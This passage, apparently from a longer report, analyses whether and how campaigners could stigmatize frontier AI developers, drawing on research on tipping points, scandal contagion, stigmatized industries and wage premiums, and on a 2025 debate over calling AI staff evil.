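Damon Centola and colleagues tested a related idea in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members saw a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members kept changing partners, and each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always insisted on a different name, and varied their share of the group from 15% to 35%.

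Groups with fewer than 25% confederates kept the old name. In groups with 25% or more, most of the other members switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. An activist in one of the failing groups would have seen almost no effect despite great persistence, and might reasonably have concluded that the group needed far more pressure than it did.

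The figure of 25% should not become a target. In the researchers' model, the tipping point depends on how many past encounters people take into account, so it would differ in other settings. The players also had nothing at stake except agreeing with each other, whereas AI companies' staff and customers have salaries and useful tools to protect. A survey in which 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society doesn't mean that a campaign needs another eight percentage points to reach Centola's 25%, because Centola's confederates never wavered, whereas the survey respondents only answered a question.

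Neither study deals directly with severity, since Granovetter's rioters and Centola's players either join in or don't. In real life, people can also compete to condemn more harshly. Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). Users who received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet tended to express more outrage later. A campaign can set the tone of its own posts, but its followers learn from the likes and shares that theirs receive.

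### How a norm outlives its cause

Once a stigma has spread, the original reason for it may no longer be what sustains it. Suppose, in Granovetter's model, that everyone in a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25 has joined a riot. If the spread of thresholds then falls back to 12, a level at which the riot would never have grown, the riot still continues, because each person sees 99 others taking part and that exceeds their threshold. It would collapse only if something drove the number of participants below about nine. Campaigners in that position could not end a stigma by reversing whatever had set it off.

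People may also enforce a norm they don't believe in. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) describes experiments in which some participants gave in to a group's mistaken judgment, for example about the quality of wines, and then publicly criticized the one person who had disagreed. The researchers think people do this to prove their agreement is sincere. If the same thing happened with AI, an engineer who had turned down a job at a frontier developer out of fear of gossip might be among the first to gossip about a classmate who accepted one. Each would take the other's behaviour as evidence that everybody still cared about the norm.

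If frontier developers agreed to every safety measure their critics wanted, the critics might say they were satisfied. But people who had learned to despise the companies wouldn't necessarily hear about the agreement, and some would see no advantage in being the first to say something kind. A company also has less reason to make concessions if the people it is negotiating with can't end the condemnation.

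Other norms do fade. The riot in Granovetter's first crowd, with thresholds from 0 to 99, is as fragile once it has formed as it was while forming. If one rioter goes home, the person with threshold 99 sees only 98 others and leaves too, followed by the person with threshold 98, and so on until the riot ends. In practice, a norm weakens when people stop seeing others enforce it, or when a new generation hasn't heard the reasons for it, as may have happened in Florida. The weaker disapproval that smokers reported after 2007 may be an example. The stalled decline in drunk driving suggests that even a self-reinforcing norm can stop gaining strength.

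A campaigner can't tell in advance whether a particular stigma will outlast its purpose or disappear before achieving it.

### Who sets the dose for AI?

The American Legacy Foundation ran a national campaign almost alone, with one budget and a contract that restrained it. Nobody has that much control over the argument about AI. Artists object to companies training models on their work, parents worry about chatbots, and office workers fear for their jobs. Safety advocates and some of the companies' own executives warn of catastrophe. Each group decides on its own how much to say and how harshly. Because Americans who morally object to one use of AI tend to object to others, condemnation that one group stirs up for its own reasons may add to everybody else's.

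News events also increase the stigma. If a chatbot encourages a suicide, or criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the coverage will reach far more people than any advocacy group could afford to reach, and at a time no campaigner chose. A group that thought the level of stigma was about right the week before would have no way to offset the increase.

A group that decides the stigma has become too strong can stop its own adverts and ask supporters to calm down, just as the foundation took down its form letter. But it can't delete other people's posts or make rival groups stop. If only the more scrupulous critics fell silent, the remaining criticism would be harsher on average. They would do better to keep talking and publicly object to the abuse, although that would add to the total exposure.

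Having many independent sources offers some protection, because one group's blunder is only a small part of what the public hears. The many people who like AI also push back. These forces limit how strong the stigma becomes, but they don't give anyone control over it.

### What campaigners could measure

To control how strong the stigma becomes, campaigners need a way to measure its current strength. They could measure exposure as advertisers do, using data such as television audience figures and view counts for posts. Severity is harder to measure because people express the stigma in private conversations and hiring decisions.

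The most direct measure would be whether people are willing to associate with AI companies' staff. Sociologists have asked similar questions since the 1920s, when Emory Bogardus devised a "social distance" scale based on whether people would accept members of a group as neighbours, colleagues or relatives by marriage. Pollsters could ask this about someone who trains frontier models, or adapt the question used in the Norwegian survey about whether most people think less of a smoker. They could then compare the answers with those about a banker or an ordinary programmer. The existing national polls on concern about AI and trust in its leaders don't include such questions. Psychologists have a tested way to measure how far people moralize the use of AI, but it would need new questions about the people who build it.

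The number of refused job offers could help show whether disapproval changes behaviour. But AI companies have little reason to publish it, and it would be hard to interpret because candidates also refuse when a rival pays more. Universities could ask graduates every year which employers they had ruled out on moral grounds. The answers could show a change long before the companies ran short of staff.

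Investor exclusions are easier to count because some large funds publish them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund began excluding tobacco producers in 2010. Researchers can also look at who owns the shares. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that institutions sensitive to social norms, such as pension funds, held less of their money in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies than in comparable firms. This method suits companies that do little besides AI. It works less well for Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet. A fund manager might feel considerable disgust and still keep the shares, because excluding Alphabet would mean giving up one of the largest companies on the stock market.

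None of these measures would detect the worst treatment, which a small number of people can inflict while average opinion stays mild. To detect it, campaigners would need counts of threats and harassment. Companies and the police hold some of that information but might not want to share it with activists.

Campaigners may also measure the stigma too late to adjust it. The evaluation of "truth" used a survey of about 50,000 students, conducted every spring since before the campaign began, and still showed no clear effect until the second year. Anyone who wants to regulate the stigma on frontier developers would need a similar survey in place before their campaign begins, and would have to hope that the stigma doesn't pass a tipping point between surveys.

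## Can stigma be kept on frontier developers and off the rest of AI?

Even a stigma of the right strength could fall on the wrong people. In 2025 Miller wrote that everyone "associated with" building artificial general intelligence should face moral stigma. Another participant in the discussion wanted to limit it to those "responsible", sparing engineers working on self-driving cars and people trying to stop AI. Miller largely agreed and had no objection to narrow systems, but wished there were better terms to separate their makers from "those trying to build a Sand God". Two people who disagreed about a lot could therefore settle on a target within a few messages. The public may not keep to that target, because stigma spreads between organizations in ways that campaigners don't choose.

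### Known associates and lookalikes

Hollywood in the early 1950s offers some of the best measurements of stigma by association, which spreads through people's dealings with one another. The studios blacklisted about 300 people suspected of communism, and Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied the effect on artists who were never on the list. Having worked with someone who was blacklisted cut an artist's chance of finding a job by 13%, according to Stanford GSB (2010), even if the two had worked together before the list existed. For actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer, the drop was 20%. The drop was larger for artists who had appeared in one of the year's ten biggest films (16%) than for similar artists in less popular films (10%), and even Oscar winners saw a drop of 9%.

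These artists couldn't have protected themselves, since nobody knew at the time which colleagues would later be blacklisted. *Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets* follows Hollywood careers as the blacklist weakened, and suggests that the penalty lasted longer for the co-workers than for the blacklisted artists. The researchers attribute this to employers, who noticed their prejudice against blacklisted people and corrected for it, but never noticed their unease about the co-workers. If so, when a campaign stops condemning a frontier developer, the company might recover its reputation before its former suppliers recover theirs.

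Stigma can also spread between organizations that have no dealings with each other but look alike. In 2002 and 2003, Swedish newspapers reported that Skandia, a large insurance group, had paid its managers illegal bonuses and let their relatives rent flats in central Stockholm cheaply. Customers withdrew their money from Skandia's mutual fund company, which had done nothing wrong, and from fund companies owned by other, innocent insurers, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Skandia scandal whose fault*.

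INSEAD Knowledge's *On the loss of legitimacy and contagion of scandals* reports that customers withdrew more money from companies that more closely resembled Skandia in structure or line of business. Withdrawals were largest when press attention was highest. Much of the money went to independent fund managers and to those with foreign owners. The researchers found no evidence that the abandoned funds performed worse, so customers gained nothing by leaving, and some missed good returns.

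The Swedish customers used a fund manager's ownership as a guide to its honesty, which they could not see directly. People judging AI companies would face a similar problem, because they can't see how much computing power went into a model or how capable the next one will be. They might instead go by what they can see, such as whether a product talks or whether its maker calls it AI.

### Which companies leave a stigmatized business?

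Condemnation of one company affects similar companies more than dissimilar ones. Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, studied when arms makers sold off their arms businesses. A company was more likely to sell after the media attacked it. Attacks on other arms makers also made a sale more likely, but the effect was smaller, and smallest when those companies belonged to a different part of the industry. If frontier development became a recognized part of the AI industry, attacks on OpenAI might worry Anthropic much more than they would worry a company that makes software for reading X-rays. But arms executives know which part of their industry they are in, and this result doesn't show that ordinary newspaper readers make the same distinctions.

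Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, examined the global arms industry from 1996 to 2007 and found that companies active in several fields attracted less disapproval, because audiences paid less attention to the stigmatized one. Boeing, for example, makes weapons, but many people think of it as a maker of airliners. This counts against Miller's expectation that a small AI laboratory would taint the whole corporation around it. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, but it also runs a search engine, a map service and YouTube, which give its customers plenty of other reasons to think well or badly of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less other business to draw attention away from their AI development.

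The history of nuclear power suggests that this difference would affect who gives up. American utilities never finished half of the reactors they planned, and Alessandro Piazza and Fabrizio Perretti examined in *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement* (2015) whether stigma helped to explain which ones. They studied 214 approved reactors that utilities completed or cancelled between 1970 and 2000, excluding those that courts or state governments had stopped. They classified about 5,700 *New York Times* articles on civilian nuclear power as positive, negative or neutral, and measured stigma as the negative share over the previous three years.

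Piazza (2016), *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries*, reports that the odds that a utility would cancel a reactor rose by about 13% on average when that share rose by one standard deviation. The estimate accounts for fuel prices, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, local protests and the utility's size, among other things. But every utility faced the same newspaper coverage in a given year, so anything else that hurt the whole industry's prospects that year could look like an effect of stigma.

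Two of their other findings matter more for steering. Negative coverage had less effect when newspapers were publishing a lot about nuclear power. Snoeren explains in *When Too Much Is Too Much* that audiences get used to repeated information or can't take it all in. Utilities that already relied heavily on nuclear power were less likely to abandon a reactor than those with mostly coal, oil or gas plants. The nuclear-heavy utilities had more invested in the technology, and the researchers think they also saw it as part of their identity.

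In AI, this means stigma would first drive out the companies for which frontier models are a sideline. The dedicated developers would stay, with fewer competitors. That might still slow development, since the companies that left would take their money with them, but the people most committed to building the technology would control more of it. An AI company that stopped training new models would also lose customers to rivals that continued, whereas utilities that cancelled reactors generally kept theirs because most were local monopolies.

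Investors may also discourage companies from leaving. When one company in a controversial industry abandons a practice, it implies that the practice was wrong, and its competitors come under pressure to follow. DesJardine, Sadri Karami and Samei (2025), in *How Common Owners Contain the Costs of Media Disapproval in Controversial Industries*, argue that this is bad for investors who own shares in several of the competitors. In data on arms manufacturers, they found that such investors bought more shares in a company after the media criticized it for something the whole industry did, especially if the criticism came from a politician. The company then conceded less to its critics. Large index funds own shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, so they have the same reason to keep any of them from publicly admitting that frontier development is shameful.

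### Selling the shares

Divestment campaigners ask universities and pension funds to sell their shares in particular companies, so the stigma has a precise target at first. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), a report from Oxford University, predicted that the sales would have little direct effect on fossil fuel companies. By its figures, university endowments had only 2–3% of their money in fossil fuels and public pension funds 2–5%, and other investors would buy the shares they sold.

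The Oxford researchers expected stigma to harm the fossil fuel industry more than the direct effects of divestment would. Mongabay's *Divestment campaign could cause considerable damage to fossil fuel industry* (2013) reports that they compared the campaign, which 41 institutions had joined since 2010, with earlier ones against tobacco, arms, gambling, pornography and apartheid South Africa. Ben Caldecott, one of the researchers, said that any direct effects of divestment "pale in comparison" with stigma, and that campaigners had also won restrictive laws in every case they reviewed. But these campaigns were all famous, so the review probably left out ones that achieved nothing.

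Later research has made the financial harm from stigma look more doubtful. Columbia Business School's *Does divesting sin stocks really hurt targeted companies* describes a study by Shivaram Rajgopal, Robert Eccles and Jing Xie. At first glance, institutions did avoid alcohol and tobacco, as Hong and Kacperczyk had found, and oil and gas too. But Rajgopal thinks it may be too simple to conclude that this hurts the companies. The arms industry gives one reason to agree, since some people who buy shares in a criticized company want it to carry on as before.

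The larger Oxford prediction, about stigma, is harder to test because an oil company's value also depends on the price of oil. Divestment also misses companies without public shareholders. The think tank Carbon Tracker estimated in 2014 that state-owned companies had 35% of the world's potential oil production up to 2050. Divestment would likewise miss a government that built its own frontier models.

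### Frontier AI and narrow AI

E-cigarettes are the most discouraging precedent for anyone who wants the public to condemn frontier models but not narrow ones. The first e-cigarette makers hoped to profit from the stigma on cigarettes by selling a cleaner alternative. Greta Hsu and Stine Grodal studied what happened using more than 1,200 documents from producers, shops, financial analysts, health officials and anti-tobacco groups, as well as interviews and over 2,000 research abstracts. UC Davis' *Promoting Advantages of Product Category, Whether It Is Craft Beer or E-cigarettes* summarizes the results.

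Smokers didn't know what an e-cigarette was, so the makers shaped it like a cigarette and put the word "cigarette" on the label. While the makers were small and independent, the press was fairly friendly. After 2012, the big tobacco companies began to sell e-cigarettes. The media increasingly called the product dangerous or unhealthy, most often in 2014, by which time all three of the largest companies had national brands. The stigma of cigarettes then spread to every e-cigarette, including those made by small firms.

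Hsu blames the tobacco companies' arrival for much of this, but reports in 2014 also suggested that e-cigarettes had become the most common tobacco product among young people, which would have alarmed parents whoever made them. In Britain, meanwhile, several leading medical bodies, including the Royal College of Physicians, kept saying that e-cigarettes were much less harmful than cigarettes. So stigma doesn't have to spread to a similar product everywhere. Its spread may depend on whether people the public trusts insist on the difference.

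Makers of narrow AI are repeating the e-cigarette makers' choice when they advertise their products as AI. The label attracts customers now, but it will expose the products to the stigma if one develops. Companies also mix narrow and frontier AI. Google DeepMind trains frontier models and built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Many small firms sell specialized tools that run on a frontier developer's model, and campaigners would have to decide whether to treat these firms as bystanders or as customers who help pay for the next model.

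Stigma can spread from one technology to another through a shared word alone. Piazza describes a study by Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2012), who asked groups of ordinary people to discuss nuclear fusion, which most of them knew nothing about. The participants extended the stigma of nuclear technology to fusion because of the word "nuclear". Yet they also made practical arguments for the benefits of nuclear technology, and seemed to treat the stigma as something they were expected to express.

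Americans who already condemn every kind of AI would probably not make the distinction Miller wants between frontier developers and the rest of AI. A legal limit on the computing power used to train a model could define that distinction, as the blood-alcohol limit did for drunk driving. But while a driver can feel drunk, a person using a chatbot doesn't know whether its model exceeds such a limit.

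### One company and another

A company is easier to single out than a type of technology because it has a name. Customers can therefore join a boycott of one AI company without understanding how the models differ, but the boycott's effect on frontier development depends on where they go next. Swedes who left insurers' funds moved their savings to independent managers, which was sensible if they wanted a manager without Skandia's faults. People who left ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini would still be paying for frontier models.

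Such a boycott can punish one company's misconduct, but campaigners who object to the whole business need customers to leave every frontier developer. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought this was realistic, arguing that changing one's browser or search engine is easier than shunning an acquaintance, and that far more people use these companies' products than know anyone who builds AI. Miller replied that nobody could organize hundreds of millions of people to give up Gmail or Windows, and preferred personal disapproval from people who know AI developers.

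Supporters of ostracism and supporters of a boycott have each found a weakness in the other's plan. Ostracism reaches only people whose friends already disapprove, and many AI developers mostly know other AI developers. A boycott of Microsoft or Google could put strong pressure on the makers of frontier models only by also punishing the makers of spreadsheets and email.

### Leaders and the rest of the firm

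Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so a campaign against them would start with a receptive audience. In principle, it would also spare junior staff. Chief executives decide what their companies build, and they are paid well enough to put up with some unpopularity.

People who have stigmatized an industry have seldom confined the stigma to one part of it. Aranda and colleagues cite research on the movement against bullfighting in Spain, where activists rarely focused on a single person or event and instead drew attention to what everyone involved had in common. This approach makes sense because if the public blames one executive, the company can replace that person and go on as before. Skandia's chief executive and board lost their jobs over the scandal, but other insurers' funds still lost customers.

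Leaders of stigmatized companies may also be hard to embarrass. *CEOs and Negative Publicity in Stigmatized Industry* (Jambai, 2023), which covers research on which chief executives get seats on other companies' boards, describes bad publicity for arms and tobacco firms as so routine that it is neither surprising nor "personally affecting" for people who work there. That may be less true of AI executives, who were admired for years and have only recently lost that admiration. But if they also got used to bad publicity, campaigners would have used up their condemnation on the people it affected least.

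### Developers and users

Being made to use AI at work is a more immediate grievance for office workers than the risks of frontier models. Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, reports on a study of workers' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. Reviews mentioned AI 240% more often in May 2026 than a year earlier. Among reviews that mentioned AI, the share that were positive about it fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, when 53% were negative.

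Part of this change may reflect who was writing. In 2019 a review that mentioned AI probably came from someone whose company made it, and even now 44% of the positive comments are about a company that is benefiting from the AI boom. But the fall is too large to dismiss. The most common complaint was fear of replacement (20%), followed by resentment at having to use AI tools (14%) and the view that the company was neglecting its main business for AI (13%). These complaints are about the reviewer's own employer, which may be an insurer or a bank rather than a frontier developer like OpenAI. Among insurance claims adjusters, for example, 98% were negative.

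Merchant argues that people's feelings about AI at work depend on how much power they have there. Directors and other senior staff, who can choose when to use AI, were the most positive. Software engineers were also more positive than negative, which matters because frontier developers recruit them.

Workers who use AI willingly can face disapproval from their colleagues. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants for *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did. The disapproval also affected how participants assessed job candidates.

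The penalty for using AI is real, but it has little to do with the stigma that campaigners want. Colleagues who think an AI user is lazy are judging that person much as people once judged pupils who used pocket calculators, without blaming the manufacturer. The penalty could even make campaigning harder. Smokers who felt despised sometimes became more defiant, and users who are tired of being called lazy may not want to hear that the company behind their chatbot is evil. Campaigners who want users as allies would do better to tell them that they aren't the target.

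### Data centers

While advocates argue about whom to condemn, many Americans have turned against data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

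An advocate of a pause might think this anger is misdirected. None of the three complaints is about what frontier models can do, and a town might have voted the same way on an aluminium smelter. A developer could meet all of them by paying for its own clean power and recycling its water, and still train the model that the advocate fears. The votes also apply equally to buildings used to train frontier models and those that store hospital records and holiday photographs.

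Another advocate might not care why people voted as they did. Frontier development needs enormous amounts of computing power, and a town that refuses to host the computers slows development even if nobody there has heard of superintelligence. One participant in the 2025 discussion recommended leaving aside abstract ideas about superintelligence and helping communities resist the things they already object to, including huge data centers in rural towns.

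Research on nuclear power gives the second advocate some encouragement. Piazza and Perretti found that antinuclear protest rose in communities within 100 miles of a newly proposed reactor. When a utility cancelled a reactor, protest grew further, as if the victory had encouraged people. When a utility finished one, local activists tended to move on to other causes. If opponents of data centers behave the same way, November's results should lead to more campaigns, and opponents will have their best chance of stopping a project before it opens.

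But safety advocates might weaken a campaign about water and electricity bills if they join it to talk about human extinction. In a study with Dan Wang, Piazza found that protests against planned reactors were more likely to end in cancellation when the protesters made fewer separate claims, and less likely when other protests around them made many different claims.

Local victories also affect frontier development less than their number suggests. A company that loses a vote can try the next county, so total computing power falls only if a great many places refuse at the same time. If computing power did become scarce, its price would rise, and frontier developers could outbid almost everyone. Smaller companies, such as a start-up with a program for reading X-rays, would run short first. Local votes could therefore slow AI while putting most of the burden on the companies that Miller and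 his critic had agreed to spare.

The two advocates could find out who is right by watching how a town votes on a data center when the developer offers cheaper electricity and a closed water system. If people then vote for it, they had objected to the bills and the water. If they still vote against it, some of the stigma has spread to AI itself.

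## What does stigma do to the people who work at AI companies?

Miller expected the first effect of stigma to be that AI developers would lose talent. Studies of other disreputable jobs suggest that many people would avoid the work. But those who stay tend to draw closer together and stop listening to their critics, and they are often the people who already had the fewest scruples.

### How people defend disreputable work

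The sociologist Everett Hughes used the term "dirty work" for jobs that other people find disgusting or degrading. In 1999 the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner drew on many studies of such workers, including undertakers and debt collectors, to ask how people in these jobs think well of themselves. They concluded that contempt from outsiders often draws colleagues together. The workers develop a shared account of why the job matters and teach it to newcomers. An undertaker may talk about comforting the bereaved and say little about handling corpses. Workers also make criticism easier to bear by dismissing their critics as ignorant or hypocritical.

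People in the arms trade may value being attacked. In most industries, people keep their distance from a colleague who gets bad publicity. Jambai describes research by Sadri and Moschieri in which people in stigmatized industries tended to embrace such a colleague, because they took the attacks as a sign of belonging.

AI companies already have a defence of their work. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that its staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), they think no rival will act as responsibly, so they have the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. They may be right, but their belief is also very resistant to shame, because someone who holds it can agree with the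 critics about the danger and still conclude that leaving would make things worse.

### Higher pay for fewer takers

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" partly because the public thought their work discreditable. He argued that if the prejudice disappeared, more people would apply and pay would fall.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested this idea in Switzerland. They asked people how immoral they considered work in various industries and compared the ratings with wages from the national labour survey. After adjusting for experience, managerial duties and other differences, they found that wages were 7.4% to 14.8% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, depending on which industries they included and whose ratings they used.

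The researchers couldn't measure every way in which arms makers and tobacco wholesalers might differ from other employers, so they also set up small labour markets in a laboratory. The 240 participants first played a dice game in which they could earn more by lying, at the possible expense of another player and of a donation for malaria treatment. About 27% lied for gain. In groups of six, participants then named the wage they would accept for writing advice to a stranger. In some groups the job was to give honest advice, while in others it was to recommend the one option out of ten that would lose the stranger money and reduce the malaria donation by one child's treatment. Everyone in a group could see photographs of the people who had taken the work.

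Almost everyone applied for the honest work. Participants who had lied in the dice game applied for the dishonest work 90.6% of the time, and those who had not applied 61.6% of the time. The dishonest job paid roughly 1.5 to 3 francs more per round, which was a large difference because the wage for honest work was moving towards 2.90 francs. This gap grew over 15 rounds, even though the people who refused could see others earning the higher wage. Employers filled fewer than four jobs a round on average in the markets for dishonest work, while the number in the markets for honest work approached six.

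Supporters and opponents of stigmatizing AI work can both cite this result. Refusal reduced the amount of harmful work, as Miller would hope, but people who were more willing to lie did a larger share of what remained. The comparison with AI is imperfect because everyone in the laboratory knew that the advice was harmful. Engineers disagree about whether frontier AI will cause a catastrophe, so someone who stays at a frontier developer may be honest but unconvinced that it will.

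American executives also seem to earn more in stigmatized industries. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies paid each executive about $279,000 a year more than other companies, after adjusting for skill, job security and corporate governance. That was 24% of the average executive's pay in their sample. The premium was largest in tobacco, and in the arms industry it rose after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. Both patterns are consistent with companies paying more when the public disapproves more.

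The extra pay seems to compensate executives for losses elsewhere in their careers. Chief executives in the three industries held 14% fewer seats on other companies' boards, and tobacco chiefs held 35% fewer. Executives who left had 68% lower odds of finding a new job within five years than executives from other industries. These effects may not occur everywhere, though. *Are there any negative career consequences for executives* reports no significant difference in pay outside the United States, and no lasting effect on directors' careers.

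Chen, Shen and Wang (2023), in *The price of reputation*, found that managers' pay rose faster with company performance in the stigmatized alcohol, gambling and tobacco industries than elsewhere. If frontier developers responded to stigma the same way, their managers would have more to gain from releasing a profitable model quickly.

Campaigners should worry more about the poor job prospects of people who leave than about the extra pay. An engineer with doubts about OpenAI can resign more easily if other employers want to hire its former staff. If those employers come to see OpenAI on a CV as a disgrace, the engineer has a reason to stay.

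### Who would leave first?

Stigma could shrink a company and also lower the share of its employees who worry about the risks. Suppose a frontier developer has 100 employees, of whom 30 worry that their work could cause a catastrophe. The worried employees already partly agree with the critics, so stigma drives out half of them but only a tenth of the other 70. The company now has 78 employees, 15 of them worried, and the worried share has fallen from 30% to 19%.

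Any employee who objects to a risky release now has fewer allies. If the company replaces the 22 people who left, and stigma deters applicants in the same proportions, the company will be fully staffed again but with about 19 worried employees instead of 30. The campaign would have slowed development only briefly and made the company less cautious for much longer.

These numbers assume that worried employees leave more readily than others. The others could instead leave more readily if they came mainly for prestige and it disappeared, while the worried ones stayed because they thought they were needed. If a tenth of the worried employees and half of the others left, the worried share would rise to 44%. Nobody has measured either rate at a frontier developer. The laboratory results favour the original assumption, since more scrupulous participants withdrew more often.

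Even if the worried employees left first, the campaign could still reduce the danger if the company couldn't replace them. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours sees the high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies as signs of a substantial talent shortage (*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 2023, substantially updated August 2024). Schneider and colleagues mention, as anecdotal evidence, that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its users' data, and that tobacco companies warn shareholders about recruitment problems caused by their image.

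Departures could also help if they became public warnings. Coxon's posts about resigning reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. One worried employee who leaves this way may achieve more than fifteen who stay and argue in meetings. But Coxon said he left because of how the companies were behaving, so although his case shows the value of a public resignation, it doesn't show that stigma causes such resignations. Most people who leave a job don't announce it publicly, and someone who left out of shame might be especially keen to avoid attention. Public resignations over AI safety are also no longer rare, and each new one may attract less notice.

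Finally, shame might change the minds of people who stay, by making them reconsider arguments they had ignored. In the example, if nine of the 63 unworried employees began to worry, the worried share would rise back above 30%. But shame could also make people defend their jobs more fiercely, as Ashforth and Kreiner would expect.

### What do AI staff think now?

Many people at frontier developers are already worried. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. After Coxon resigned, two of his former colleagues publicly supported some of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads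 another team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," according to Nolan.

If Marks is right, campaigners can't assume that staff build these systems because they haven't been told about the danger. If the worried employees left, the company would also lose more than the invented example implies, because they would include many of its decision-makers. Their departure might slow development more, but it would also remove the people best placed to stop a dangerous project.

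Hubinger and Marks criticized their industry under their own names while working in it. People with less seniority may find this harder. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. When the agency asked why, 42% said they feared the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing shares in their company. Yet 72% said they would personally support a pause on AI capabilities.

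The survey behind these figures covered "AI workers", a broad term that could include someone who builds a chatbot for an airline. Its question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so a worker who kept quiet about the chatbot getting flight times wrong would count. The figures therefore don't show that 82% of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic are hiding fears of catastrophe. A survey by AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, should be more informative because AIWI plans to admit only employees of six frontier developers and to verify that they work there.

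The workers who stayed silent said they feared their own industry, where speaking up can damage a person's reputation. A campaign to stigmatize AI work would add pressure from outside the industry, so a worried engineer could lose friends for staying at the company and still risk their career by criticizing it.

Money adds to the pressure to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one and risked about $2 million in shares, which AIWI puts at 85% of his family's net worth. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", meaning pay so good that people stay longer than they think they should. This pressure to stay may ease if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, because staff could then sell their shares and afford to leave.

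In the 22 whistleblower cases that AIWI has collected from seven AI and technology companies, some whistleblowers kept their jobs and others founded new organizations. But the people who suffered most for speaking up may be reluctant to have their stories published, so these cases may make whistleblowing look safer than it is.

### Condemning the work or the worker

In 2025 Miller asked AI safety advocates to find the courage to call the people building advanced AI evil. Miller argued that we naturally pass moral judgment on people, not on abstractions such as a competitive race, and that parents who believed someone was endangering their children would denounce that person. In Miller's view, if advocates say AI companies are risking every child's life and then go to parties with the staff, the public will conclude they don't mean it. Miller suspected that many advocates held back because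 the staff were their friends, housemates and old classmates.

Miller proposed that advocates first denounce AI staff, including those who work on safety, as "traitors to our species". The staff would then go through intense shame, despair and ostracism. Afterwards, advocates would offer them a "path towards redemption" by joining the campaign against their companies and exposing what they had seen there.

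Several people in the discussion agreed that the work was terrible but did not want to call the workers evil. One cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of hooligans, and his wife Berurya tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. This participant was happy to tell a researcher "The work you're doing is evil", but thought that calling the researcher evil would end the conversation and make it harder for the researcher to change gradually. Another had protested outside AI companies and supported some stigma on working there, but preferred to say that the staff were committing an atrocity, which describes their work without judging what they are like in the rest of their lives.

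Miller replied that advocates had already tried polite conversation for a decade and well-meaning people had joined the companies to improve them, but AI capabilities had still advanced faster than safety. Miller also rejected the idea that the staff were good people caught in a bad system. Miller considered it an individual failing that they ignored their own qualms because the companies paid them so much.

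Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and was one of the intended targets, then joined the discussion and doubted that the tactic would work. By then other participants had brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, and one had hinted that AI staff were like him. Much of Barak's extended family died in the Holocaust. Barak called such comparisons abhorrent and was willing to talk to people with different opinions about AI risk, but not to people who compared AI researchers to Nazis.

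Barak's reply is direct evidence of how a safety-minded employee responded, but it is only one person's reaction, and the targets of a campaign always have a reason to say that it won't work. Still, the reply fits what smokers and fur owners said about being shamed. The comparison to Eichmann came from people debating what "evil" means, not from Miller's original post, which shows again how little control the person who starts a condemnation has over its severity.

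Barak could not say how the argument affects people who haven't joined a company yet. A student choosing between OpenAI and a cybersecurity firm might read the same discussion and pick the cybersecurity firm. Shaming current staff could therefore reduce the number of applicants even if it persuades none of the staff, but it would also prevent the conversations that Barak was offering to have.

Another participant said that campaigners against nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and tobacco had mostly attacked companies, executives and politicians and left researchers alone. If that is right, Miller's plan has few precedents.

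### Shame with a way back

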